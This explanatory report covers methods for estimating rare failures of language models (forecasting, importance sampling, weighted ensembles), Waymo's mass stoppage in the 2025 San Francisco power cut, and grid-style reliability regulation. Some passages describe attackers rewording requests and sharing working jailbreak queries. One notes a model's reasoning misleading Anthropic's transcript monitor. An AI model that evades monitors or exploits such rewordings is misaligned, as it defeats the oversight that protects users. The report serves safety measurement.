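Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation software differed from the real product. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For everyday chat, old queries are a reasonable guide to new ones. Forecasts based on WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent traffic.

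For many categories the rate barely changed from one model to the next, and overall the method did no better than assuming no change. The data left out business customers and OpenAI's coding agent, and Williams and colleagues say they have not shown that the method would still work after a sudden expansion in what models can do. They also forecast average rates, and a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. A developer could try to combine the two approaches by measuring elicitation probabilities on real conversations and extrapolating from the highest.

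Forecasts can become much less accurate when the mix of queries changes. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts in their password game from only the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) found that the estimated probability of runaway or repetitive answers varied substantially with the set of prompts they sampled from. They advise against reading such figures as rates in real use. A tail estimate therefore depends on both the model and the population of queries, much as a power plant's credit depends on the grid around it.

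Attackers can shift that population on purpose. The attacks in the 2025 study were non-adaptive, meaning the model writing them got no feedback on which ones worked. A real attacker can keep rewording a request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that ordinary rewording, not intended as an attack, can change the chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the most effective of 25 rewrites raised that chance from about one in 7 million to one in 700.

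The same paper's forecasts of worst-case risk on unseen queries performed well, but the test was easy. The researchers split the rewrites at random, so nearly every request in the deployment set also had rewrites in the evaluation set. If an attacker invented a new kind of request, the evaluation set would contain no rewrites of it.

In the worked example, only about one query in 98 million would succeed more than half the time. That figure is reassuring if queries arrive at random. But unlike severe weather, a successful query can be copied. If an attacker finds one by deliberate search and posts it online, thousands of people may use it the next day, and its share of the traffic will no longer depend on how rare it was in the test distribution.

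Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study such shifts. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, and suggest building test sets from earlier usage or a small trial release, though they note that a trial can't capture changes over time. They also compare forecasting with its main alternative, searching directly for inputs that make a model fail. A search may find failures too rare to matter in practice, or miss real ones because it covers the wrong inputs. Since the two methods fail in different ways, the researchers see value in comparing them.

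Anthropic's most practical suggestion is to keep forecasting after release. A developer would track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, refit the line as queries arrive, and estimate how much longer the deployment could continue at low risk. The data would include new kinds of query as users sent them, and the forecast would need to reach only days or weeks ahead. The developer would have to sample many answers to each suspicious query, which takes a lot of compute, although the method needs precise estimates only for the highest-scoring ones. Continued forecasting could give useful warning when risk builds gradually, but little or none when someone publishes a new attack that works on the first day.

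## Sampling methods for one-in-a-million failures

Anthropic's forecasts start from the chance that a single query makes a model misbehave, which can be tiny. The obvious way to measure it is to run the query many times and count the failures. In 2026 several research groups published methods that take less compute. Most of them sample where failures are common and then correct the estimate for that bias.

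### What a clean record shows

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run, independently. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p that would have given such a clean record less than a 5% chance. The limit is where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

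p ≈ 3 ÷ n

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model Qwen3-8B was trained to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures. By what statisticians call the rule of three, that result excludes only failure rates above one in 670. Showing that the training had made failures rarer required a few hundred thousand runs.

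Demonstrating a failure rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 470,000. A model that fails once in 100,000 runs has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 without a failure, while a model that fails once in a million has a 74% chance. To have a good chance of proving its claim, a developer therefore needs a model with a failure rate about a tenth of the one claimed.

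Estimating a failure rate takes more runs than setting an upper limit on it. In a summary of *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues say it takes about 10 million runs to estimate a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

The grader also has to be far more accurate than usual. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 and the true failure rate is one in 100,000, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

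### Two arguments from 1993

Engineers faced this problem earlier with flight-control software, where the target may be one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that no practical amount of testing could measure reliability at this level.

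They also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities. Different programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and measuring how often they do so takes as much testing as the original problem. AI developers who add a monitor to a model face the same difficulty. If the model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs and the monitor misses one case in 1,000, harm gets through once in a million runs only if the misses are unrelated to the misbehaviour. The two can be closely related, as when the reasoning of Mythos 5 misled Anthropic's transcript monitor.

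Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the question from the other side, by asking how much confidence a clean record justifies. If a tester has no other evidence and starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after n clean runs

chance that the next m runs are also clean ≈ n ÷ (n + m)

After n test runs without a failure, the chance that the next n runs will also be free of failures is therefore about even. A service that answers a billion queries a day handles 300,000 in 26 seconds. If it had 300,000 clean test runs before launch, its chance of running for the first minute without a failure is about 30% by this formula.

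Other evidence, such as the record of earlier products or the quality of the design process, can improve those odds, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could justify claiming a failure rate of one in a billion. Such evidence is probably even weaker for language models, because nobody can yet check a large model's behaviour by inspecting its design, and a new version may fail in ways its predecessor did not.

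Neither argument rules out measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times higher than one in a billion. Repeating a short query also takes little compute, although an agent's run may last for hours. Unlike flight software, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the chance of that complete answer, even if the model has never produced it.

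### Finding failures in an altered model

Importance sampling uses those probabilities. The tester makes an altered version of the model that fails more often, collects failures from it, and gives each one a weight that corrects for the alteration. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and q(y) the probability that the altered version does. F(y) is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it is not. From N answers drawn from the altered version,

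estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ F(y) × p(y) ÷ q(y)

If the altered version is 50,000 times more likely than the original to give a certain bad answer, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/50,000 of a failure. Over many repetitions, the estimate averages out to the true rate, as long as the altered version can produce every failure the original can.

A hypothetical model fails in 10 of every million runs, and each failure takes one of two forms. The tester draws 1,000 answers from an altered version of the model. The table compares a good alteration with a poor one.

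| | Original model | Good alteration | Poor alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of form A | 1 in a million | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of form B | 9 in a million | 45% | 1 in a million |
| Weight of each A failure | | 0.00002 | 0.000002 |
| Weight of each B failure | | 0.00002 | 9 |
| Typical estimate from 1,000 runs | 0 | 10 in a million | 1 in a million |

With the good alteration, about 500 of the 1,000 runs fail and the estimate has a standard error of about 3%. Plain sampling would need 100 million runs to match that.

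The poor alteration also makes half the runs fail, but nearly all of them in form A. In 999 out of 1,000 attempts, the tester sees no form B failure and reports a tenth of the true rate. In the remaining attempt, one form B failure appears, and its weight of 9 raises the estimate to 900 times the true rate. The average over all attempts is correct, but a tester who makes only one attempt will get a badly wrong rate.

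The tester also gets no warning, because every observed failure has the same weight and the usual checks make the estimate look very precise. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limit in its own method, which monitors how widely the weights vary. The weights can look stable even when the sample is missing a whole family of failures.

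Reichherzer and colleagues found cases where reweighting greatly underestimated the failure rate. On one security coding task, direct sampling produced 21 failures, a rate of about one in 8,300. The reweighted estimate from 1,024 runs was about one in 640,000, and its 95% interval excluded the true rate by a wide margin. None of the failing programs from the direct count had appeared among the altered model's failures. A tester could not have known this without the direct count, which the method is meant to make unnecessary.

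Reichherzer and colleagues' preferred estimate for that task was only 31% too high. They measure how quickly the failure rate changes as the alteration gets weaker, and extend that trend back to the original model. This method is less sensitive to missing forms of failure, but it assumes that the trend stays straight. For a version of the model from earlier in its training, the estimate was five times too high on the same task. They calculate both estimates from the same runs. A large gap between the two is a useful warning, though agreement doesn't prove that either is right.

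### How rare, and how much cheaper

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports the longest direct counts of harmful answers. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, which anyone can download, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request without trying to get round the models' safeguards. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of requests, but 74% of requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. Llama also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but less safe with more than 1,000 samples per request.

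The same researchers then shifted the models' internal activations to make harmful answers more common, and reweighted the results. Their estimates generally matched the 10,000-sample counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The reweighting is stable only if the altered model stays close enough to the original, so they tuned the size of the shift on a tenth of the requests.

Yang and colleagues instead alter the model's weights by training. Training needs a signal before any failure has appeared, so they reward progress towards something that tends to accompany the failure. If the failure were an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the signal could be the probability of a delete command. Deletion attempts without the extra permissions would waste some samples, but the final count would exclude them. A signal that missed one route to the failure would be worse, because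 it would recreate the poor alteration in the table.

The method was tested on 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2. Most of the events were a particular word appearing in a short text. For words with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in texts of 50 tokens, about 1,100 samples put the estimate within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time. Plain sampling would need about 92 million, roughly 84,000 times as many. The ratio falls to about 950 once training is included.

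The computation needed for training makes the method a poor choice for more common events. It estimated the probability of one three-word sequence, about 1 in 390, using a twelfth as many samples as plain sampling but about 59 times as much computation.

Weighted ensemble sampling uses the original model rather than an altered one. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model partway through its answers, make extra copies of the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and drop some of the others. Suppose 95 of 100 unfinished answers look harmless and five look suspicious. The tester continues with 50 of each, weighting each harmless answer by 0.95 ÷ 50 and each suspicious one by 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001. If four of the suspicious answers and none of the harmless ones end in failure, the estimated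 failure rate is 4 × 0.001, or 0.4%.

Because the text always comes from the original model, testers can reuse the samples when the definition of harm changes. In one test, Liu and colleagues widened the definition until failures were 6.6 times as common. Reused samples from the activation method gave an estimate 58% too low, while those from the weighted ensembles gave estimates within about 15% of the correct rate. A tester could also rerun the activation method for the new definition, but this would take more computation.

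The saving was modest, however. On toxic stories from a small model, the best version in the main comparison needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. A version that scored unfinished answers only by their toxicity so far needed more samples than plain sampling.

### Which estimates had a known answer

A tester can trust a one-in-a-million estimate more if the method has already correctly estimated a known failure rate. The table compares the methods on that basis.

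| Method | Rarest rate checked | What counted as a failure | Saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted activations | About 1 in 10,000 | Harmful answers | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Iterative unalignment | About 1 in a billion | Mostly particular words in short texts | Over 800 times less computing for the rarer words |
| Trend between two versions of a model | A few in 100,000 | Insecure code | About 1,000 labelled runs instead of up to hundreds of thousands |
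| Weighted ensemble | About 1 in 80,000 | Toxic stories | About 2 times fewer samples at best |

Iterative unalignment has by far the strongest check, because the true rate of a target word can be measured almost exactly. At every step, a model assigns some probability to the target word, even when it writes a different one. Adding up these probabilities until the word first appears, then averaging the totals over many texts, gives the word's true rate to within about 1%. This method doesn't work for events such as "the agent deleted important data", so the best-verified results are for the least dangerous events.

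For harmful answers, direct counts can confirm only much higher failure rates. At a rate of one in 10,000, a count of 10,000 samples contains one failure on average, so it can't confirm anything rarer. The activation study still reports estimates as low as five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model. Its estimate of one in 7 million for Llama 3.1 8B, from the earlier comparison of reworded requests, is also too low for its direct counts to confirm. The researchers did check that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers quickly. That supports the high estimates, but the low ones would be wrong if the method missed a form of failure.

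The reference for the toxic stories is also imprecise. It comes from about a million samples, which at a failure rate of one in 80,000 contain only about 13 failures, so its standard error is roughly 28%. Liu and colleagues report average errors of 1% to 4% for their best versions and 10.5% for one rival, but these differences are too small to confirm with such a reference.

A method that works on moderately rare events may also fail on rarer ones. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample rare texts by repeatedly rewriting the end of a text and accepting or rejecting each change. When Yang and colleagues tried this on words with known rates, it was accurate for the more common words but never found the target word when its rate was below about one in 100,000.

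### Scoring an estimate of almost nothing

Even when the true failure rate is known, the ranking of methods depends on how the evaluator penalises errors. Under squared relative error, an estimate of zero receives a penalty of 1 and an estimate ten times too high receives a penalty of 81, so a method that always reported zero would rank above one that cautiously overestimated the rate tenfold.

Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes an adjustable penalty. For a true rate r and an estimate e,

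penalty = r^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − r) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = r to t = e

The number α sets how much worse it is to estimate too low than too high. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. Whatever the settings, the penalty is lowest for a correct estimate, so nobody can gain by shading a figure up or down. With ε so small that it makes no difference, the penalties are:

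| α | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 40.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 |

The choice of α changed which method performed best. The researchers used transformers with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often random inputs would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. Their own method was best or tied for best at α = 1.5. At α = 2, an older method did better because it tended to overestimate. For a decision about releasing a model, α = 2 is easier to defend, since a low estimate gives false reassurance. An evaluator should fix α before seeing the results.

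The true rates here ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion and came from about 4.3 billion samples. A one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times in that many samples, so even these reference rates are rough at the rarest end.

### Failures that cluster on a few inputs

In the five-nines study, Kim and colleagues varied the inputs by changing the numbers in school mathematics problems, which gives a huge supply of questions with known answers. Five nines means 99.999% reliability, or 10 failures per million, compared with 1,000 per million at 99.9%.

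The failures were very unevenly spread. On one problem, about 82% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came from certain values, such as those that required it to multiply 35 by 43. Kim and colleagues therefore sample more heavily from the inputs on which models fail more often. Across three models, this took up to 156 times fewer runs than sampling all inputs equally. With this method, they also found that models with indistinguishable scores on standard benchmarks can have quite different failure rates.

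Clustering makes the failures easier to measure, and perhaps easier to fix. It also makes the overall failure rate less applicable to settings where some inputs are more common than others. The study treats all the number combinations as equally likely, but a shop that sells 35 boxes of 43 items every day would see many more failures than the estimate implies. If the search misses a cluster, the estimate will be too low, just as when an altered model misses a form of failure.

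This approach works on a closed model such as Gemini because the tester needs only its answers. Importance sampling over answers also needs their probabilities, and the methods that change activations or weights need access to the model's internals, which developers have but most outside evaluators of closed models do not. The best weighted ensembles also use the model's internals, though a simpler version can work without them.

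Eshra and colleagues' method likewise needs only prompts and answers, and they applied it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme answers, searches near them for worse ones, and repeats. If each step keeps the worst tenth, six steps reach one-in-a-million answers. The random prompts are strings of tokens that few users would type, so the method is mainly useful for comparing models.

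### From one prompt to a deployment

Most of the methods above estimate the failure rate for one prompt at a time. The failure rate for a whole deployment also depends on each prompt's share of the traffic.

Suppose a model fails once in a billion runs on 99.99% of its traffic and once in 100 on the other 0.01%. The overall failure rate is about one in a million, and almost all of it comes from that 0.01%. Measuring the failure rate on the common prompts more precisely would barely change that estimate.

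In an extreme case from the activation study, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B was zero for one request but 14% for the worst of its 25 rewordings. Extrapolating across queries, as Anthropic does, is one way to estimate the risk across a deployment from such results.

Reweighting is less certain for prompts than for answers. Testers who oversample bad answers can calculate the exact weights from the model's own probabilities. But the weights for oversampled dangerous prompts depend on how often users send them, which testers have to estimate because it can't be calculated from the model. Grid planners similarly have to estimate how often severe winters occur.

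Long agent runs make the method even harder to use, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at every token. If the original model is consistently 1% less likely than the altered one to choose each token, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 0.00004. If it is consistently 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000. With weights this far apart, a few runs can dominate the estimate. The tests of iterative unalignment used texts of at most 50 tokens, and the activation study used single questions and models that do not reason before answering. Anthropic's incidents involved runs that lasted for hours. They also depended on a faulty test environment, so no amount of sampling in a correctly isolated environment would have reproduced them.

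## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

Most of the sampling methods estimate how often one model fails on one prompt. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs its driving software in hundreds of cars in the same city, so it also faces the risk that many will fail at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than remote staff could answer them. Some cars blocked junctions while they waited. In grid terms this was an adequacy failure, with a shortage of available staff instead of electricity. Waymo's crash statistics are very good, but they do not measure this risk.

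### From noon to 5:55 p.m.

Fortune (2025) reported that the power cut began with a fire at a substation and affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it should go and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog.

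Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stayed at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and had a total of 1,593 "stoppage events". The CPUC defines these as stops of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo first claimed that the number was confidential, then released it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is more cars than were in the area. The average was about two stops per car.

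Waymo points out that the count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion or other drivers. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, people had to retrieve the car.

A few stops did much more damage than the others. SFCTA reported that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to testimony in The Voice of San Francisco.

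### A shortage of remote staff

The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. On an ordinary day, cars send requests for help at different times and for unrelated reasons, so a small team can serve a large fleet. During the power cut, many cars needed help at once because the traffic signals were dark.

If s assistants are on duty and each request takes m minutes, the team can answer s ÷ m requests a minute. When λ requests arrive each minute and λ is larger than that,

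growth of the queue per minute = λ − s ÷ m

waiting time for a new request ≈ length of the queue ÷ (s ÷ m)

Suppose 20 assistants take half a minute per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, most cars get a prompt answer. At 45, the queue grows by five a minute. After 16 minutes, 80 requests are waiting and a new one takes two minutes to reach an assistant, long enough to count as a stoppage. After half an hour, the wait is nearly four minutes. An increase in requests of less than a third is enough to make a smoothly running fleet stall all over the city. A threshold like this would explain why Waymo's cars coped with the power cut for five hours before they began to stall.

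Unanswered requests also carry over, whereas unmet electricity demand mostly doesn't. The car keeps waiting, so the shortage can outlast the surge that caused it, and the car may block others in the meantime. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in images of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. Writing for Stanford CIS, he argued that staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

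The power cut also affected the backup arrangements. Waymo told city supervisors that the surge had delayed answers on the first-responder hotline. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out cellular networks too, and a car without a connection can't reach an assistant however many are on duty. In Texas in 2021, cold weather similarly hit both the gas plants and their fuel supply.

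### What the crash rate measures

Waymo's published safety record covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. The table gives Waymo's rates per million miles. The crash counts and intervals are calculated from Waymo's figures, using the statistical method Waymo uses for its charts.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | 95% interval | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
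| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.03 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 | 82% |

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes on non-freeway roads in the same counties, with more weight on the areas where Waymo drives most. For the any-injury benchmark, Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It doesn't adjust the benchmarks for the two more severe outcomes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. Every benchmark is far outside Waymo's interval, so chance can't explain the difference.

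An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. The researchers read reports of robotaxi incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile. The size of the advantage is less certain. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the study found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, whereas Waymo reports 71% fewer injury crashes in Phoenix and 90% fewer in San Francisco. The two analyses count different crashes in different years. Teoh and colleagues also compare Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the busy districts where its cars operate.

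None of these rates would reflect the December stoppages. Waymo's statistics include a stopped car only if a collision follows, so 1,593 stops without a collision would not raise the crash count.

Counting stops per million miles would help, but it would still miss the main problem, which is many cars stopping at once. The rate can be the same whether the cars stop at different times or all together, as with the average outage rate in the invented ten-plant grid. Remote staff could easily handle 1,593 stops spread over a year, which is four or five a day.

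The confidence intervals have the same limitation. They assume that crashes occur independently, so they account for chance variation but not for a software fault or a disaster that causes dozens of crashes in one night.

A fleet-level measure would count an event whenever more than a stated number of cars were stuck in traffic at once, waiting for help. For each event, the operator would report the largest number stuck at once, how long the event lasted and the total time cars spent blocking traffic. Outsiders can't calculate these figures for December. By the CPUC's definition, the 1,593 stops lasted at least 53 hours in total, but that total includes stops that obstructed nobody. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

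### Was stopping the safe response?

A car that is unsure about a dark junction usually does less harm by waiting than by driving into cross traffic. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days, and its crash record suggests that a cautious design works. The city's streets also had problems that Waymo did not cause, and officials had advised residents to stay at home. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge such technology on data from millions of miles rather than on "a single viral video".

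A severity-weighted average supports this view. Waymo had about 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark predicts for the miles it has driven. For the outage to cancel that benefit, 29 stoppages would have to be as bad as one serious-injury crash. Few people would consider those equally bad, given that nearly all of the cars eventually drove on by themselves.

But a fixed weight for every stop is too simple. One car that waits for two minutes on a quiet evening is a nuisance. When hundreds of cars wait during a disaster, one of them is much more likely to be blocking an ambulance, and more people need ambulances. Each stopped car could therefore do far more harm in an earthquake than in the December outage. Waymo's fleet still does less harm than human drivers on average, but whether it does less on the worst days depends on a disaster that hasn't happened yet, and the December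 outage is only a limited guide to it.

Waymo could also have been cautious without leaving the cars in the junctions. It later directed them to pull over and park, and could have done so sooner. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune that the failure was in operational management, not software, and that Waymo should have stopped the service earlier. Waymo said it hadn't done so because it wanted riders to reach their destinations and because the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

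### After the outage

Waymo's main changes reduce the number of requests for remote assistance. In its filing, Waymo said it had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. At the March 2026 hearing, a Waymo product director said the company could now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and began to prioritise urgent problems.

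Removing the cars' need to ask for help at dark signals is a better remedy than hiring a few more assistants, because it prevents the surge in requests. It does less for surges with other causes, and it makes the cars depend on one shared message that could mislead all of them if it were wrong. Missy Cummings, an engineer who has advised US safety regulators, called for backup remote operations in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo declined to tell the supervisors when it would increase its capacity.

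The fleet had more trouble, from other causes, on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks and traffic jammed. Mayor Daniel Lurie attributed much of the disruption to Waymo and said manual overrides meant for public safety staff had reportedly not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events.

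In November, Waymo paused its service after several robotaxis couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported the pause on the 18th. A day earlier, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (KTVU, 2026) covered a state order that followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. These events show that dark signals were only one of several conditions that can affect many cars at once. Finding out whether the fix for dark signals works would still take another large power cut or a realistic simulation of one.

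Waymo paused all service in San Francisco at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before more storms arrived, according to Barmann (2026) in *Monday Morning Headlines*. An early pause keeps cars from blocking flooded streets but leaves passengers without a ride in bad weather. Smith made a similar point to ABC7 about keeping robotaxis away from major events, noting that a hospital technician still has to get to work. A fleet-level measure would therefore have to count hours of withdrawn service as well as stoppages. Otherwise an operator could meet any limit on stoppages by pausing service whenever conditions looked difficult.

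## Who sets and enforces a reliability standard

A good measure of rare failures changes little unless someone can require companies to report it and set the worst acceptable result. On the US power grid, these jobs belong to different bodies. NERC, supervised by FERC, writes rules for running the grid, while states, regional bodies and grid operators decide how much spare supply is enough. Several proposals for regulating AI would copy NERC or the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator. The AI laws passed so far rely mainly on published safety plans, incident reports and audits, and none limits how often a model may fail.

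### Power over the trees, but not over the reserves

According to *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, a 2024 law review article by Macey, Welton and Wiseman, utilities founded NERC in 1968 as a voluntary body. After North America's largest blackout, in August 2003, Congress replaced the voluntary system with mandatory rules by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act.

FERC's *Reliability Explainer* describes how NERC makes a rule. Experts draft it in meetings that the public may watch, and ten groups vote on it, including power plant owners, transmission operators and large customers. Household customers have no vote. A draft that wins a supermajority goes to NERC's board and then to FERC, whose approval makes it binding. More than 80 such rules apply today. One requires transmission owners to keep trees away from their lines, because trees have been a major cause of cascading blackouts.

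NERC and FERC can both penalise a company that breaks a rule, sometimes by more than $1 million a day for each violation. The highest penalties are usually for egregious violations, such as those that lead to a cascading blackout. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act requires a penalty to fit the seriousness of the violation and reflect the company's efforts to correct it.

Section 215 gives neither body authority to order new power plants or lines, or "to set and enforce compliance with standards for adequacy". NERC can therefore fine a transmission company that lets trees grow into its lines, but it can't fine anyone because a region has too few power plants. NERC must assess resource adequacy periodically, but states keep their own authority over it as long as they don't contradict a NERC rule. For example, Texas's utility commission set the state's three-part standard.

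States defended this boundary when NERC proposed a rule for calculating the reserves needed to meet a one-day-in-ten-years criterion in all or part of 14 states and the District of Columbia. FERC's *Planning Resource Adequacy Assessment Reliability Standard* (2010), a notice proposing to approve the rule, lists what planners must consider, including fuel deliveries, extreme weather and outages that share a cause. The rule does not require planners to build anything, but Ohio's utility commission called it a capacity requirement presented as a planning tool, arguing that nobody would study the grid using one criterion and then buy power plants using another.

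FERC approved the rule in *Planning Resource Adequacy Assessment Reliability Standard* (2011) because it requires only analysis and documentation. FERC said states could use the results as they saw fit and that other criteria remained acceptable. Ohio still had a good practical point, since most utilities already based their reserves on one day in ten years. An updated version took effect in 2018, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Regional Standard BAL-502-RF-03 up for five-year review* (2023).

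Lawmakers could give AI developers a similar duty by requiring them all to run the same analysis and publish the result, without setting an acceptable failure rate. If Ohio was right, any reference rate in the analysis would soon become the target.

### Records, forecasts and inquiries

NERC has no power over adequacy, but it collects performance records for power plants in its *Generating Availability Data System (GADS)*. Reporting is compulsory for conventional units and solar plants of at least 20 megawatts, and for wind farms of at least 75 megawatts that opened in 2005 or later. Owners of plants and transmission lines report every quarter, according to WECC's *GADS and TADS Reporting Due by February 15, 2026*.

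The database covers both plants that ran normally and plants that failed, so analysts can calculate failure rates and track them over time. DiGangi (2026), in *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise*, reported that unavailable energy rose in 2025 by 39.8 terawatt-hours at coal plants and 19.1 terawatt-hours at gas plants. NERC also studies individual seasons, and for winter 2024–25 it found that about 3% of winter capacity was under a corrective action plan (NERC, 2025).

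NERC also publishes forecasts. For winter 2026–27, it warned that parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England could run short of power in extreme weather if pipelines or transmission lines became a bottleneck (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*). In its latest ten-year assessment, it projected that summer peak demand could grow by 224 gigawatts, up from 132 in the previous edition (Power Magazine). State regulators can use such warnings to justify new power plants but aren't required to.

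FERC and NERC investigate major events together. They did so in 2021 and, according to FERC, again after the Arctic cold of early 2026. Their findings have not always led to action. Macey and colleagues cite a Texas Tribune report that NERC explained how generating equipment failed in a 2014 cold snap in the South, and that Texas grid operators ignored its recommendations. Regulators introduced mandatory cold-weather rules for power plants only after the far worse blackout of 2021.

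### An industry that votes on its own rules

Macey and colleagues argue that self-regulation suited the grid when regulated monopolies ran nearly all of it. A utility could charge its customers for the cost of reliability plus a profit. It also had reason to watch neighbouring utilities, because their failures could spread and damage its own equipment. Regulators also knew who was responsible when something went wrong.

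Competition has since made it less clear who holds that responsibility, and wind, solar and batteries require expertise that NERC's traditional members are less likely to have. NERC also leaves most data collection and modelling to companies in the market. Macey and colleagues conclude that its structure favours established kinds of power plant and want more direct government oversight.

The criticism needs some qualification, because section 215 requires NERC to be independent of the grid's owners, users and operators, though they have a say in choosing its directors. FERC can also send back a weak rule. But a rule that most of the industry dislikes is unlikely to win a supermajority in the first place.

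AI developers only partly meet the old conditions for self-regulation. They have the expertise. One developer's accident doesn't damage a rival's equipment, but it may bring stricter regulation for both, which gives them some reason to watch each other. They have no captive customers who must pay for extra safety.

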